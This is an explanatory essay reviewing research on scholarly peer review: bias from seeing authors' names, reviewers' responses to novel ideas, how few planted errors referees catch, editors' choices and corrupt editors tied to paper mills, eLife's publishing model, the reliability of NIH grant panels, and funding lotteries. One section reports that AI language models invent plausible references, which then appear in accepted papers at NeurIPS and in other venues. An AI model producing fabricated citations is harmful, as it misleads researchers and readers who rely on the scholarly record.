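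Evidence of bias against women is less consistent. Having a female author lowered the odds of a favourable score at WSDM by 22%, an effect that was statistically significant only when Tomkins and colleagues pooled it with earlier experiments. At *Functional Ecology*, blinding made no difference to how women fared relative to men. *Behavioral Ecology* published more papers with female first authors after it adopted double-blind review in 2001, but so did comparable journals that had not switched. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, conclude from such conflicting studies that biases about social identity depend heavily on context.

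### Is a name useful information?

A reviewer can reasonably give some weight to an author's name, because reviewers misjudge papers and an author's record is also evidence of quality. Suppose one review has a reliability of 0.34, the average for journal referees, and all disagreement between reviewers is independent noise. The best estimate of a paper's quality then gives about one-third of the weight to the reviewer's impression and two-thirds to the usual standard of comparable authors.

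But journals ask several reviewers. The average of three independent impressions has a reliability of 0.61, so the authors' record should have a weight of only 39%. If each reviewer gives it 66%, it still has a weight of 66% in the average. A misleading reputation also biases the reviewers in the same direction, so they amount to fewer independent judges. An editor who believes that track records are informative would do better to collect blind reviews and consider the record once, at the end.

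Authors' names may give reviewers little information about a paper's quality. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* reports a field experiment that compared single-blind and double-blind ratings of 530 conference submissions. Both sets of ratings predicted eventual publication about equally well. Both also predicted the quality of posters, but neither predicted the quality of accepted talks. Single-blind reviewers favoured papers with senior co-authors and rated papers with Asian first authors lower than those with white first authors, so the names influenced the ratings without clearly making them more accurate.

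Seeing authors' names can, however, make reviewers look more reliable. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes research in which reviewers of the same paper disagreed more when they couldn't see who wrote it. The researchers regard this as a disadvantage of blinding. But names give reviewers a shared cue, which raises agreement whether or not the cue is accurate, so the lower agreement under blinding may better reflect how much reviewers agree about the paper itself.

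### What blinding can and can't fix

Blinding works only if reviewers don't recognise the author, and they often do. In a survey of reviewers who received anonymous manuscripts at *Functional Ecology*, about 60% said they knew or suspected who had written them, and 90% of their guesses were at least partly right, so roughly half had identified an author. Fox reports that they worked it out from the study's location, the organism, the methods and the references. Few had seen the paper as a preprint, a version posted online before review.

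Blinding still reduced the advantage of authors from rich countries. Some reviewers didn't know who had written the paper, and those who only suspected may have been less influenced than reviewers who saw the names. If reviewers who guessed correctly behaved partly like those who had been told, the difference between the blinded and unblinded arms understates the effect of knowing who wrote a paper.

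The authors who gain most from being recognised are probably the easiest to recognise. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified authors from the paper alone with 40–50% accuracy, rising to 80% for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Some work, such as a paper about a large and famous computer system, is impossible to disguise. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011, partly because anonymity had become hard to maintain.

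Another weakness of optional anonymity is that a missing name may itself suggest to reviewers that the author isn't famous. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals whose publisher had begun to encourage authors to remove their names, and found that more prominent first authors were less likely to do so.

Editors also see authors' names. Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the *Functional Ecology* data in *Editors are biased too*, controlling for reviewers' bias and the quality of the papers. Among highly rated papers, editors were more likely to invite a revision if the first author was a man from a highly developed country. Srivastava and colleagues propose hiding authors' names from editors as well.

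### Are reviewers biased against new ideas?

Hiding applicants' names doesn't prevent reviewers from marking down a proposal because its idea is new. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested whether reviewers did this in a grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 reviewers, who weren't told who had written them. To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team counted how many pairs of those keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature.

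The most novel proposal would score an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel one on a ten-point scale, after adjustment for topic, author and format. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional proposals, a little more novelty went with higher scores.

This result is less certain than the random assignment suggests. Reviewers were randomly assigned to proposals, but novelty was not, and novel proposals may differ in other ways. Without the adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The adjusted figure comes from 689 evaluations, or only around 50 proposals at about 14 evaluations each, and the model included a separate adjustment for each topic keyword. Boudreau and colleagues report that adding more information about the authors didn't change the result, but with so few proposals, the estimate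 depends heavily on choosing the right adjustments. They also acknowledge that the most novel proposals may really have been less promising.

The random assignment does support their other main finding, that researchers are harsher on work close to their own. Evaluators whose expertise was furthest from a proposal scored it about a point higher than those whose expertise was closest. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more faults. If so, a proposal that happens to get outside evaluators scores higher than an equally good one that gets specialists.

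Journals seem to favour novelty. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing*, analysed submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that researchers rarely cite together. Journals were more likely to accept more novel manuscripts, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic about less novel ones.

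Both findings can be true, partly because the studies measured novelty differently. An unusual mix of references may correspond to the moderate novelty that Boudreau's evaluators liked, while a pair of topics that nobody has combined is a more radical departure. The University of Michigan's summary of the journal study, *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022), describes the favoured work as novel but well situated in the existing literature. A manuscript also comes with results, whereas reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the idea will work.

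Editors may also account for some of the difference. In an earlier version of the journal study, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2021) found that reviewers at the top journal were neutral about novelty but that editors strongly selected for it. The medical school figures are the evaluators' own scores, before anyone with an editor's discretion could intervene.

Journals can also judge only what authors send them. Armstrong (1982), in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, drew on earlier research to offer a sardonic formula for getting published, which included not challenging existing beliefs and not obtaining surprising results. If researchers tone down their boldest papers or send them to less selective journals, a study of acceptance rates will miss it. Wang and Veugelers, in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that published novel papers tend to appear in journals with lower-than-expected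 impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal), and that recognition comes late. This could be true even if each journal favours the more novel of the papers it receives.

### The same methods with different results

The cleanest evidence of bias against ideas comes from experiments that change a paper's results but keep its methods the same. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Michael Mahoney sent referees versions of a psychology manuscript with identical procedures. They were much harder on the manuscript when its results contradicted their theoretical views.

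Emerson and colleagues (2010), in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, ran a similar experiment at orthopaedic journals. They planted the same errors in two versions of a fabricated manuscript, one reporting that a treatment made a difference and the other that it didn't. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version. They also caught more of the planted errors in the negative version and rated its methods lower, which can't be explained by any good reasons a journal might have to prefer positive results.

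The two experiments found different biases. Mahoney's referees favoured results that fitted their own theories, and Emerson's reviewers favoured a finding that a treatment worked. Neither bias is the same as disliking novelty, since a positive result can be new and a failed replication of a famous finding can be surprising. In both cases, reviewers seem to scrutinise a paper harder when they dislike its conclusion.

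### Following other reviewers

Lane and colleagues (2022), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, asked evaluators to score research proposals. The researchers then showed them other scores for the same proposal, randomly varying whether these were higher or lower, and let them revise their own. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Sharing scores could therefore make a panel more cautious even if nobody offered a new argument.

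Proposals that divide reviewers would suffer most from this. They may not be the novel ones, since Teplitskiy and colleagues found that journal reviewers disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others. Conformity may still penalise unusual work in grant competitions, where reviewers judge proposals before the results are known.

Speaking first seems to matter less than one might expect. At ICML 2020, another large machine-learning conference, Stelmakh and colleagues randomly asked either the reviewer who liked a paper most or the one who liked it least to open the discussion. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, they report no detectable effect on which papers the conference accepted.

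That result is compatible with Lane and colleagues' findings. The ICML reviewers had written their own reviews before the discussion, and changing who opened it didn't change how many people were on each side. The trial is evidence against the first speaker having special influence, but reviewers could still have given way to a majority or to a harsh score. It also doesn't show what happens in meetings where people haven't formed an opinion before someone else speaks.

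Reviewers at WSDM discussed each paper without a rebuttal from the authors, and they changed only 73 of nearly 2,000 scores. Reviewers at ICLR 2025, who had read rebuttals, changed almost a third of theirs. The conferences differ in too many ways for this to be a proper test, but it suggests that many of the changes at ICLR were responses to the authors and not just to the other reviewers.

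## Journal editors: catching errors and choosing papers

Referees advise a journal's editor, who decides which papers to publish. The editor also chooses which manuscripts to send out for review, who reviews them and what to do when the reviews conflict. According to Elton's *A Defense of Peer Review*, most rejections are desk rejections, which editors make before any outside expert has seen the paper.

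An editor's choice of referees can affect whether a paper is accepted. In the medical school's grant competition, evaluators were harsher on work close to their own. If journal referees behave the same way, an editor who picks the closest specialists makes rejection more likely, perhaps without realising it.

Editors also have to settle many disagreements between reviewers. Elton cites five studies in which two reviewers agreed 45% to 75% of the time on whether to accept a paper, so editors faced a split on at least a quarter of papers. An editor can side with the better-argued report or ask a third reviewer, who breaks the tie but adds only a little information.

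Journals justify this power by saying that they keep errors out of the literature and pick the better work. Researchers have tested both claims.

### Errors planted on purpose

For *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. *The Peer Review Process* reports that none found more than five. Hiding the authors' names made no detectable difference, and neither did asking reviewers to sign their reports. Some of the reviewers didn't know they were in an experiment, so the artificial setting probably doesn't explain the poor results.

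A larger trial at the *BMJ* had a similar result. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues planned to send 607 reviewers three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%.

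Reviewers can still reach the right verdict without finding most of the errors. Even among reviewers with no training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper. One serious flaw is enough to justify rejection, and some reviewers may have stopped looking once they found one. The trial therefore casts more doubt on reviewers' ability to correct papers than on their ability to screen them. But a real paper may have only one serious error, and a reviewer who catches 30% of such errors will usually miss it.

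Adding reviewers helps less than one might hope. If three reviewers each had a 29% chance of catching any given error, and their misses were independent, together they would catch 64%. The true figure is probably lower, because some errors are easier to spot than others and reviewers may all catch the same ones. The flaw they noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. The editor also has to act on what the reviewers find, and the area chairs at NeurIPS seldom mentioned a point that only one reviewer had raised.

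The *BMJ* trial also tested training. One group of reviewers attended a day-long workshop, another received materials to study at home, and a third got no training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) report in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* how many of the nine major errors each group then found.

| | No training | Workshop | Home study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
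| Third paper, about six months later | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

By the third paper, the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for how well reviewers had done at the start. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reviewed ten trials and concluded that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews. Its evidence on catching errors comes from one trial, in which trained reviewers caught an average of 3.25 errors and the others caught 2.7. Those figures closely resemble the last row of the table, so most of what anyone knows about training people to catch errors may rest on this one experiment.

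Elton found four studies that planted errors in manuscripts, in which reviewers caught between 15% and 34% of the errors. He warns that the studies all date from 1998 to 2008 and come from two medical journals. Reviewers in physics or economics might do better. Reviewers also miss errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Aczel and colleagues note that 18% of statistical results in psychology journals were wrongly reported.

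More prestigious journals don't obviously catch more errors. Spreadsheet software sometimes converts gene names into dates, and *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* describes a study that found more of these errors in higher-ranked journals. The reason may be that those journals publish longer lists of genes, but their editors and reviewers still weren't removing the mistakes.

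### References that don't exist

Reviewers often seem not to look up references, though anyone can. AI language models sometimes invent plausible references, and recent audits have found many of these in papers that had passed review. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, and its staff checked every reference the software flagged. They confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026). Each paper had three to five reviewers.

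Ansari classed 66 of the 100 as complete fabrications. One had "John Smith and Jane Doe" as its authors, and another had "Firstname Lastname". A few were harder to catch because they included a working link to an unrelated paper, which would satisfy a reviewer who clicked on it without reading the title.

That year, NeurIPS had told its reviewers to flag invented references. Its board pointed out that a bad reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper, since an author may have asked an AI model only to format the citation (Goldman 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*).

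The true number is probably higher. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, estimate that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025 had at least two references that were likely invented. Their automated search counts a seriously wrong author list as a failure, whereas GPTZero's people confirmed each case by hand, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Invented references are also becoming more common. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in 0.28% of papers at three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2.59% in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE, a conference on teaching computer science, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. In biomedicine, one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023 and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to a *Lancet*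 letter summarised by the librarian Aaron Tay. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that papers and preprints from 2025 contained at least 146,932 invented references, and that journals caught only a fraction of them.

AI isn't responsible for all of these. *GhostCite* (2026) found a reference to a non-existent paper in the proceedings of a 2022 security conference, held before ChatGPT was released. Authors copy references from databases and from one another, and 41.5% of researchers surveyed for the study said they pasted in citation data without checking it.

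These audits show whether anyone checked the references, which is a much narrower question than whether reviewers judged the paper well. Russinovich and colleagues could check a paper's references for about four cents. But as Tay points out, software that confirms a cited paper exists does not confirm that the paper supports the sentence citing it. Someone still has to read the sentence and the cited paper to check that.

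### Do editors pick the better papers?

To learn whether editors choose well, researchers need to know what happened to the papers editors rejected, and journals rarely share those records. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, obtained records for 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Of these, 808 were eventually published somewhere.

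The journals' judgments generally predicted citations. Among the rejected papers, those that editors turned away without review later received fewer citations than those sent to referees, and papers with lower referee scores were also cited less. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

The three journals accepted only about 6% of the manuscripts. If they had picked the same number at random from the 808 that were eventually published, they would have had about a one in three chance of missing all 14. The result therefore doesn't show that editors are worse than chance at recognising exceptional work, but it gives little support to the idea that they are good at it. It also fits the evidence from NeurIPS that committees agree least about which papers are the very best.

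Card and DellaVigna (2020), in *What Do Editors Maximize?*, matched nearly 30,000 submissions at four economics journals to their later citations. Referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations, and editors followed them closely. Editors gave more weight to referees who had published a lot, although those referees' recommendations predicted citations no better than other referees' did.

But citations are a weak measure of quality. A famous journal attracts readers to the papers it publishes, so an editor's decision can partly cause the success it seems to predict. Card and DellaVigna tried to correct for this by using differences in how lenient editors are. Researchers also cite papers to criticise them, large fields produce more citations than small ones, and well-known authors get cited because people know them. Yin and colleagues found that even invented references disproportionately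 credit scholars who are already prominent.

To judge editors by how often the papers they choose are cited, we need to know how much fame inflates citations. In Card and DellaVigna's data, papers by prolific authors received more citations than other papers with equally favourable reports. Either fame attracted the extra citations, or referees and editors held prolific authors to a higher standard, which is the opposite of the prestige bias found when reviewers saw Vernon Smith's name. Card and DellaVigna asked economists to compare pairs of published papers, and the answers suggested that fame explained only a small part of the difference. This isn't conclusive, because the economists may have been impressed by the same names.

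### Corrupt editors

This assumes editors are trying to choose good papers, but some work with paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fabricated or low-quality papers. A dishonest editor is more useful to a mill than a dishonest referee, because the editor can pick referees who will approve the paper or ignore those who object. Adding referees doesn't prevent this if the same editor chooses all of them.

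In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, Richardson and colleagues (2025) looked for such editors at *PLOS ONE*, a very large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. They flagged 45 editors whose papers had later been retracted, or had drawn critical comments online, far more often than chance would explain. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of its retracted ones. A paper handled by one of them was therefore about 33 times as likely to be retracted as one handled by any other editor.

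A high retraction rate alone doesn't prove corruption, since a careless editor in a field targeted by paper mills could have one too. But carelessness doesn't explain nearly as well why more than half of the flagged editors had written papers that the journal retracted, or why some of them regularly handled one another's submissions.

Conferences have the same problem. *Opening Pandora's box* (Pirelli, 2026) matched titles that sellers had advertised on social media to 2,062 papers in 366 conference proceedings of the IEEE, a large engineering society. At the worst-affected conference, these made up 23.5% of the papers. The matches show that mills got their papers published, but not whether they deceived the organisers or had their help.

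### Should anyone decide before publication?

If referees miss most errors and editors overlook some of the best papers, perhaps journals should stop deciding what researchers can publish. In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, Heesen and Bright (2021) argue for abolishing review before publication. Scientists would post papers in open archives when they judged them ready, and journals would select and review papers already public. Results would circulate sooner, and researchers would no longer spend months resubmitting a manuscript to one journal after another.

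Heesen and Bright find that the effects of abolishing prepublication peer review that they can assess with reasonable confidence are either good or neutral. They conclude that, on present evidence, abolition is at least as good as the current system in every respect and better in some. The weak point in their argument is that it sets aside the effects that are hard to assess. Nobody has good evidence on how much bad work authors hold back because they expect a referee to catch it, and this benefit of peer review may be large.

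Elton defends the current system mainly by arguing that it improves papers. In a 1994 study at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, manuscripts improved on 34 of 35 quality measures between submission and publication, with some of the largest gains in how authors discussed their study's limitations. In a survey of 3,040 scientists, 90% said peer review had improved their work. Heesen and Bright could reply that referees can give the same advice after a paper is public. Elton thinks it is naive to expect authors to act on that advice once they have their publication.

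He also argues that expert gatekeepers save other scientists from chasing false leads, and gives the 3,200 papers on cold fusion as an example. The example supports his argument less than it seems to, because the original claim appeared in a refereed journal.

The biology journal *eLife* has tried something close to what Heesen and Bright propose. Its editors still choose which submissions to review, but since 2023 they have not accepted or rejected papers after review. The journal publishes every paper it reviews, along with the referees' reports and a short assessment that rates the importance of the findings and the strength of the evidence. Authors can then revise the paper or leave it as it is. Editors therefore now decide whether *eLife* will publish a paper at the desk-rejection stage, when they make their first and quickest judgment of it.

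eLife's assessments describe evidence using a fixed set of words: "inadequate", "incomplete", "solid", "convincing", "compelling" or "exceptional". Hardwicke and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical appraisal of eLife's assessment vocabulary*, asked 301 people with graduate degrees to rate studies described in these terms, and only 15% put the words for evidence in the intended order. With a clearer set the researchers devised, 67% did. Readers may therefore learn less from the ratings than the editors intend, though the wording would be easy to fix.

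The harder problem was that other institutions wanted a pass-or-fail verdict. Many universities and funders judge researchers partly by their journals' impact factors, which the company Clarivate calculates. In late 2024 Clarivate objected that *eLife* was publishing papers whose own reviewers had found the evidence inadequate, and decided it would no longer index every paper in the journal. *eLife* lost its impact factor. It agreed to send Clarivate only the papers whose evidence its editors had rated "solid" or better, which restored a pass mark for indexing.

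## Grant panels and funding lotteries

Grant panels have to judge research before it is done, using only a plan and the applicant's record. They usually also have to rank good proposals against one another, because the funder can't afford them all.

### How a panel reaches a score

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, describe how panels worked at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research:

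1. An NIH official assigns each application to three panel members with relevant expertise. They write critiques and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), both overall and on five criteria: significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment.
2. The official averages the three overall scores and removes the weaker half of the applications, which get no discussion and no money.
3. At the meeting, the three reviewers announce their scores and summarise their critiques. The whole panel then discusses the application, and the three announce their final scores.
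4. The other members score it privately. They are supposed to stay between the lowest and highest of the three announced scores, or tell the panel if they don't.
5. The panel's score is the average of all the members' final scores multiplied by ten, so it runs from 10 (best) to 90.

The NIH then converts the score into a percentile, the application's rank among everything that panel reviewed that year. Its institutes generally fund applications in order of percentile until the money runs out. The worst percentile that still gets funded is called the payline.

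### Four panels, one set of applications

NIH review meetings are confidential, so Pier and colleagues set up four panels of their own. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers to judge 25 real cancer applications with the names changed. The NIH had funded 16 of these on the first attempt and the other nine after revision. For those nine, the reviewers saw the original, rejected version.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of judges. Like kappa, it is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

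| Scores | Agreement within a panel (alpha) | Agreement between panels (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, before the meeting | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Three reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Before discussion, agreement was higher between panels than within them because the between-panel figure compares averages of three reviewers' scores. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if single reviewers agree at 0.09, averages of three should agree at 0.23, which matches the observed figure. Discussion then increased agreement within panels and reduced it between them. Three panels gave one application final scores of 20, 29 and 50, and the fourth panel never discussed it.

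The recordings suggest how this happened. In one panel, all three reviewers of an application gave it a 4, and the chair objected that this was a very good score for something with such serious problems. All three changed their scores to 5, and the application received a final score of 50, while another panel gave the same application a 30. Each panel seems to have developed its own sense of what a 4 meant.

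Some of the agreement within panels comes from the rules, since members are supposed to stay within the range that the three reviewers have announced. The finding that panels moved apart is also fragile, because only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel. But a larger Finnish experiment also found no benefit from meeting. Two panels scored the same 65 proposals, and their scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores (Wang, 2026, *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*). The two NeurIPS committees barely converged after discussion either.

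A year later, Pier's group published an analysis of the reviews that 43 reviewers had written before any meeting, and found no agreement among them about the quality of the 25 applications, in either the scores or the written critiques. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that each reviewer turned weaknesses into a score consistently, but no two did it the same way.

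### Why strong proposals make reviewers look bad

All 25 applications were good enough to win funding eventually, and reviewers will always seem to agree less when the proposals are similar, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. So this result is not proof that grant review is arbitrary, although some people have taken it that way.

Suppose six proposals deserve scores of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and reviewers' scores scatter around those values with a variance of 3. The deserved scores have a variance of 2.9, so the reliability of one review is 2.9 / (2.9 + 3), or 0.49. For the best two proposals alone, the deserved scores have a variance of 0.25, and reliability falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 3), or 0.08, though the reviewers' errors are no larger.

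Real data show the same effect. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities, one preliminary score had a reliability of 0.34, and the average of three had a reliability of 0.61. Among roughly the best two-thirds of the same applications, the estimated reliability dropped to zero.

That drop exaggerates the problem, because the "best" applications were chosen by their average scores from these same reviewers. Those averages would hardly differ however well the reviewers could tell applications apart. A fairer test uses new reviewers, as Pier's experiment did. In Arbuzov's model, new reviewers would still agree at 0.20 about the top tenth of such a pool, whereas the 95% confidence interval for agreement in Pier's study ran from 0 to 0.14. Restriction of range therefore probably explains most of the lack of agreement, but perhaps not all of it.

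Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, asked 412 scientists to judge three NIH proposals each from a set of 48, so every proposal had about 26 reviewers. Half of the proposals had won funding at the first attempt and half only after revision. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.2, and it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, possibly because a person's grants and publications are easy to count. Forscher and colleagues point out that this kind of shortcut can be reliable without being valid.

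Forscher's pool also left out proposals that never won funding, but an older experiment at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) included them. Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) took 150 proposals in chemistry, physics and economics, half of them funded, and sent each to about four new reviewers. The new ratings would have reversed the decision for 25% of the proposals. If the new ratings had been unrelated to the original decisions, half of the decisions would have changed, so Cole and colleagues concluded that whether a proposal is funded depends about half on its merits and its author, and half on the luck of who reviews it.

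Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that Cole and colleagues had treated changes in ratings as reversed decisions. They counted a reversal whenever the new average rating moved a proposal from one half of the sample to the other, but NSF officials also read reviewers' comments, and no official decided on a proposal a second time. Harnad also argued that the reversals were only a dramatic way of presenting the correlation between the old and new ratings, 0.60 to 0.66. By that correlation, NSF reviewers in the 1970s were about as consistent as the NeurIPS committees of 2021, which look more arbitrary mainly because they accepted under a quarter of the papers.

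The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), gives similar figures for complete pools of applicants. It covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was 0.18 to 0.29, and the reliability of an application's average score was 0.50 to 0.65. These funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, which researchers often treat as the threshold for good reliability.

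Replacing the harshest or most erratic reviewers wouldn't help much, since stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues found that hand-picked specialists disagreed with one another about 15% more than otherwise expected.

Grant reviewers agree more easily on what to reject than on what to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application 81–82% of the time for the weaker applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the best. As at NeurIPS, part of this gap is a statistical effect of how few applications meet the standard for funding. The gap still matters to a funder that can pay for only one application in ten, because most of its hard choices are among the strong ones.

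### Do better scores lead to better research?

Two groups used the same NIH records to find out whether panels' scores predict results, and they came to opposite conclusions.

Li and Agha (2015; annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*) followed 137,215 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's publications, past grants, experience and institution. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%. Panels therefore seem to learn something from a proposal that they couldn't learn from the applicant's CV.

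*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If a funder chose half of these projects by score, a project from the more cited half would have a 58% chance of being chosen, compared with 50% under random selection. Of the grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

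Restriction of range accounts for some of the difference, since Fang and colleagues left out the weaker grants, where there were larger differences for scores to detect. The two groups also asked different questions. Li and Agha estimated how much results differ on average between better and worse scores, while Fang and colleagues asked how well a score predicts what one grant will produce. In Fang's data, a score ten points worse went with 96 fewer citations on average, a large gap when the typical grant had about 128. That gap matters a good deal when averaged over thousands of grants, but citations vary so much (their standard deviation in the full data was 574) that it is little help in predicting which of two grants will be cited more.

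Both analyses also suggest that scores are most informative at the very top. Fang and colleagues found significantly more citations for grants with a percentile of 2 or better, and little difference among the rest. Li and Agha also found the steepest differences among the best-scored grants. Almost any system would fund those grants. The panel's scores mainly affect decisions near the payline, which is around the 10th percentile at some institutes, and scores in that range predict least.

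Neither group could follow rejected applications, but a temporary increase in funding let other researchers study some that would normally have been rejected. Wang describes how stimulus money let the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute fund 165 grants that had missed its payline, alongside 458 that had met it. Researchers found no clear difference in citations per million dollars. The extra grants were smaller and shorter, and the comparison is too rough to prove that the two sets of grants were equally good, but it suggests that quality doesn't drop sharply at the payline.

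Which applications get funded also depends heavily on who sits on the panel. In an Australian study that Wang cites, researchers redrew the reviewers' scores at random many times. Of the 620 funded applications, 59% would sometimes have been rejected, and only 9% of all 2,705 applicants would have been funded every time.

### Drawing lots

If reviewers can recognise weak proposals but can't reliably rank the good ones, a funder could use a partial lottery, in which experts screen the proposals and the funder draws at random from those that pass or tie. Supporters think this would save reviewers' time and keep prejudice out of close decisions. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, add that when money is scarce, one negative review is often enough to get a proposal rejected, so a few individuals can steer a whole field.

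In 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council became the first major funder to run a funding lottery. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, the council's reviewers reject weak projects without ranking the others, and the council then funds projects chosen at random from the rest until the budget is spent. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, adopted a similar system in 2022 for grants of up to £10,000.

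The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance only to break ties, which it identifies with a statistical model. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes the method. The model estimates each proposal's quality from its scores, allowing for noise in the reviewers, and puts an interval around the estimate to show its uncertainty. If the foundation can afford *k* proposals, the *k*-th highest estimate becomes a provisional funding line. The foundation funds every proposal whose interval lies wholly above the line, rejects those whose intervals lie wholly below it, and draws lots among the rest for the remaining grants.

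In this invented example, the funder can afford three proposals, so the line is at 4.7, the third-highest estimate.

| Proposal | Estimated quality (higher is better) | Interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.4 | 5.0–5.8 | Funded |
| B | 4.9 | 4.4–5.4 | Lottery |
| C | 4.7 | 4.2–5.2 | Lottery |
| D | 4.6 | 4.1–5.1 | Lottery |
| E | 4.4 | 3.9–4.9 | Lottery |
| F | 3.6 | 3.2–4.0 | Rejected |

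B, C, D and E compete for two places, so each has an even chance.

Goldberg and colleagues find a flaw in the reasoning behind this. B is probably better than E, so a funder that trusts its own model should pick B and C. They prove that when a funder knows how its scores relate to quality, some fixed choice does at least as well on average as any lottery.

Their own defence of lotteries is that funders shouldn't trust such models that much. Suppose the funder knows only that the four intervals overlap, so any order among these proposals could be right. If it picks B and C when D and E are the better pair, it gets neither of the proposals it wanted. If it draws two at random, it will get one of the better pair on average, whatever the true order. A lottery protects against the worst case, but it gives up any useful information in the estimates.

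The simpler systems in New Zealand and Britain waste more information, because a brilliant proposal has the same chance of funding as one that barely passed. Some New Zealand applicants seem to share this concern. Campus Morning Mail's *Research life's a lottery* reports a survey in which several liked the idea of a lottery if the council funded outstanding proposals first.

### What lotteries have changed

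The clearest change so far is in who applies. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) covers the first three years of its trial. Applications rose by about 70%, from around 600 to over 1,100 in the latest round, and about 60% passed the quality check and entered the draw. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 19% of applications, up from 13%, and received 17% of awards, up from 11%.

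Those figures show that nearly all of the change in awards came from the change in applicants. Asian and Asian British researchers won slightly less than their share of awards both before and after the lottery was introduced. Removing reviewers' preferences from the last step doesn't seem to have made much difference in itself, but the prospect of a draw may have encouraged applications from people who had expected to lose. The trial has no comparison group, so other changes since 2022 could also be responsible.

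A 70% rise in applications also cuts each applicant's chance of success by about two-fifths if the number of grants stays the same. In the 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards, and 19% of applicants succeeded. Its reviewers now only have to decide whether each proposal is good enough, but they have many more to read. Applicants may well be spending more time in total on unsuccessful bids.

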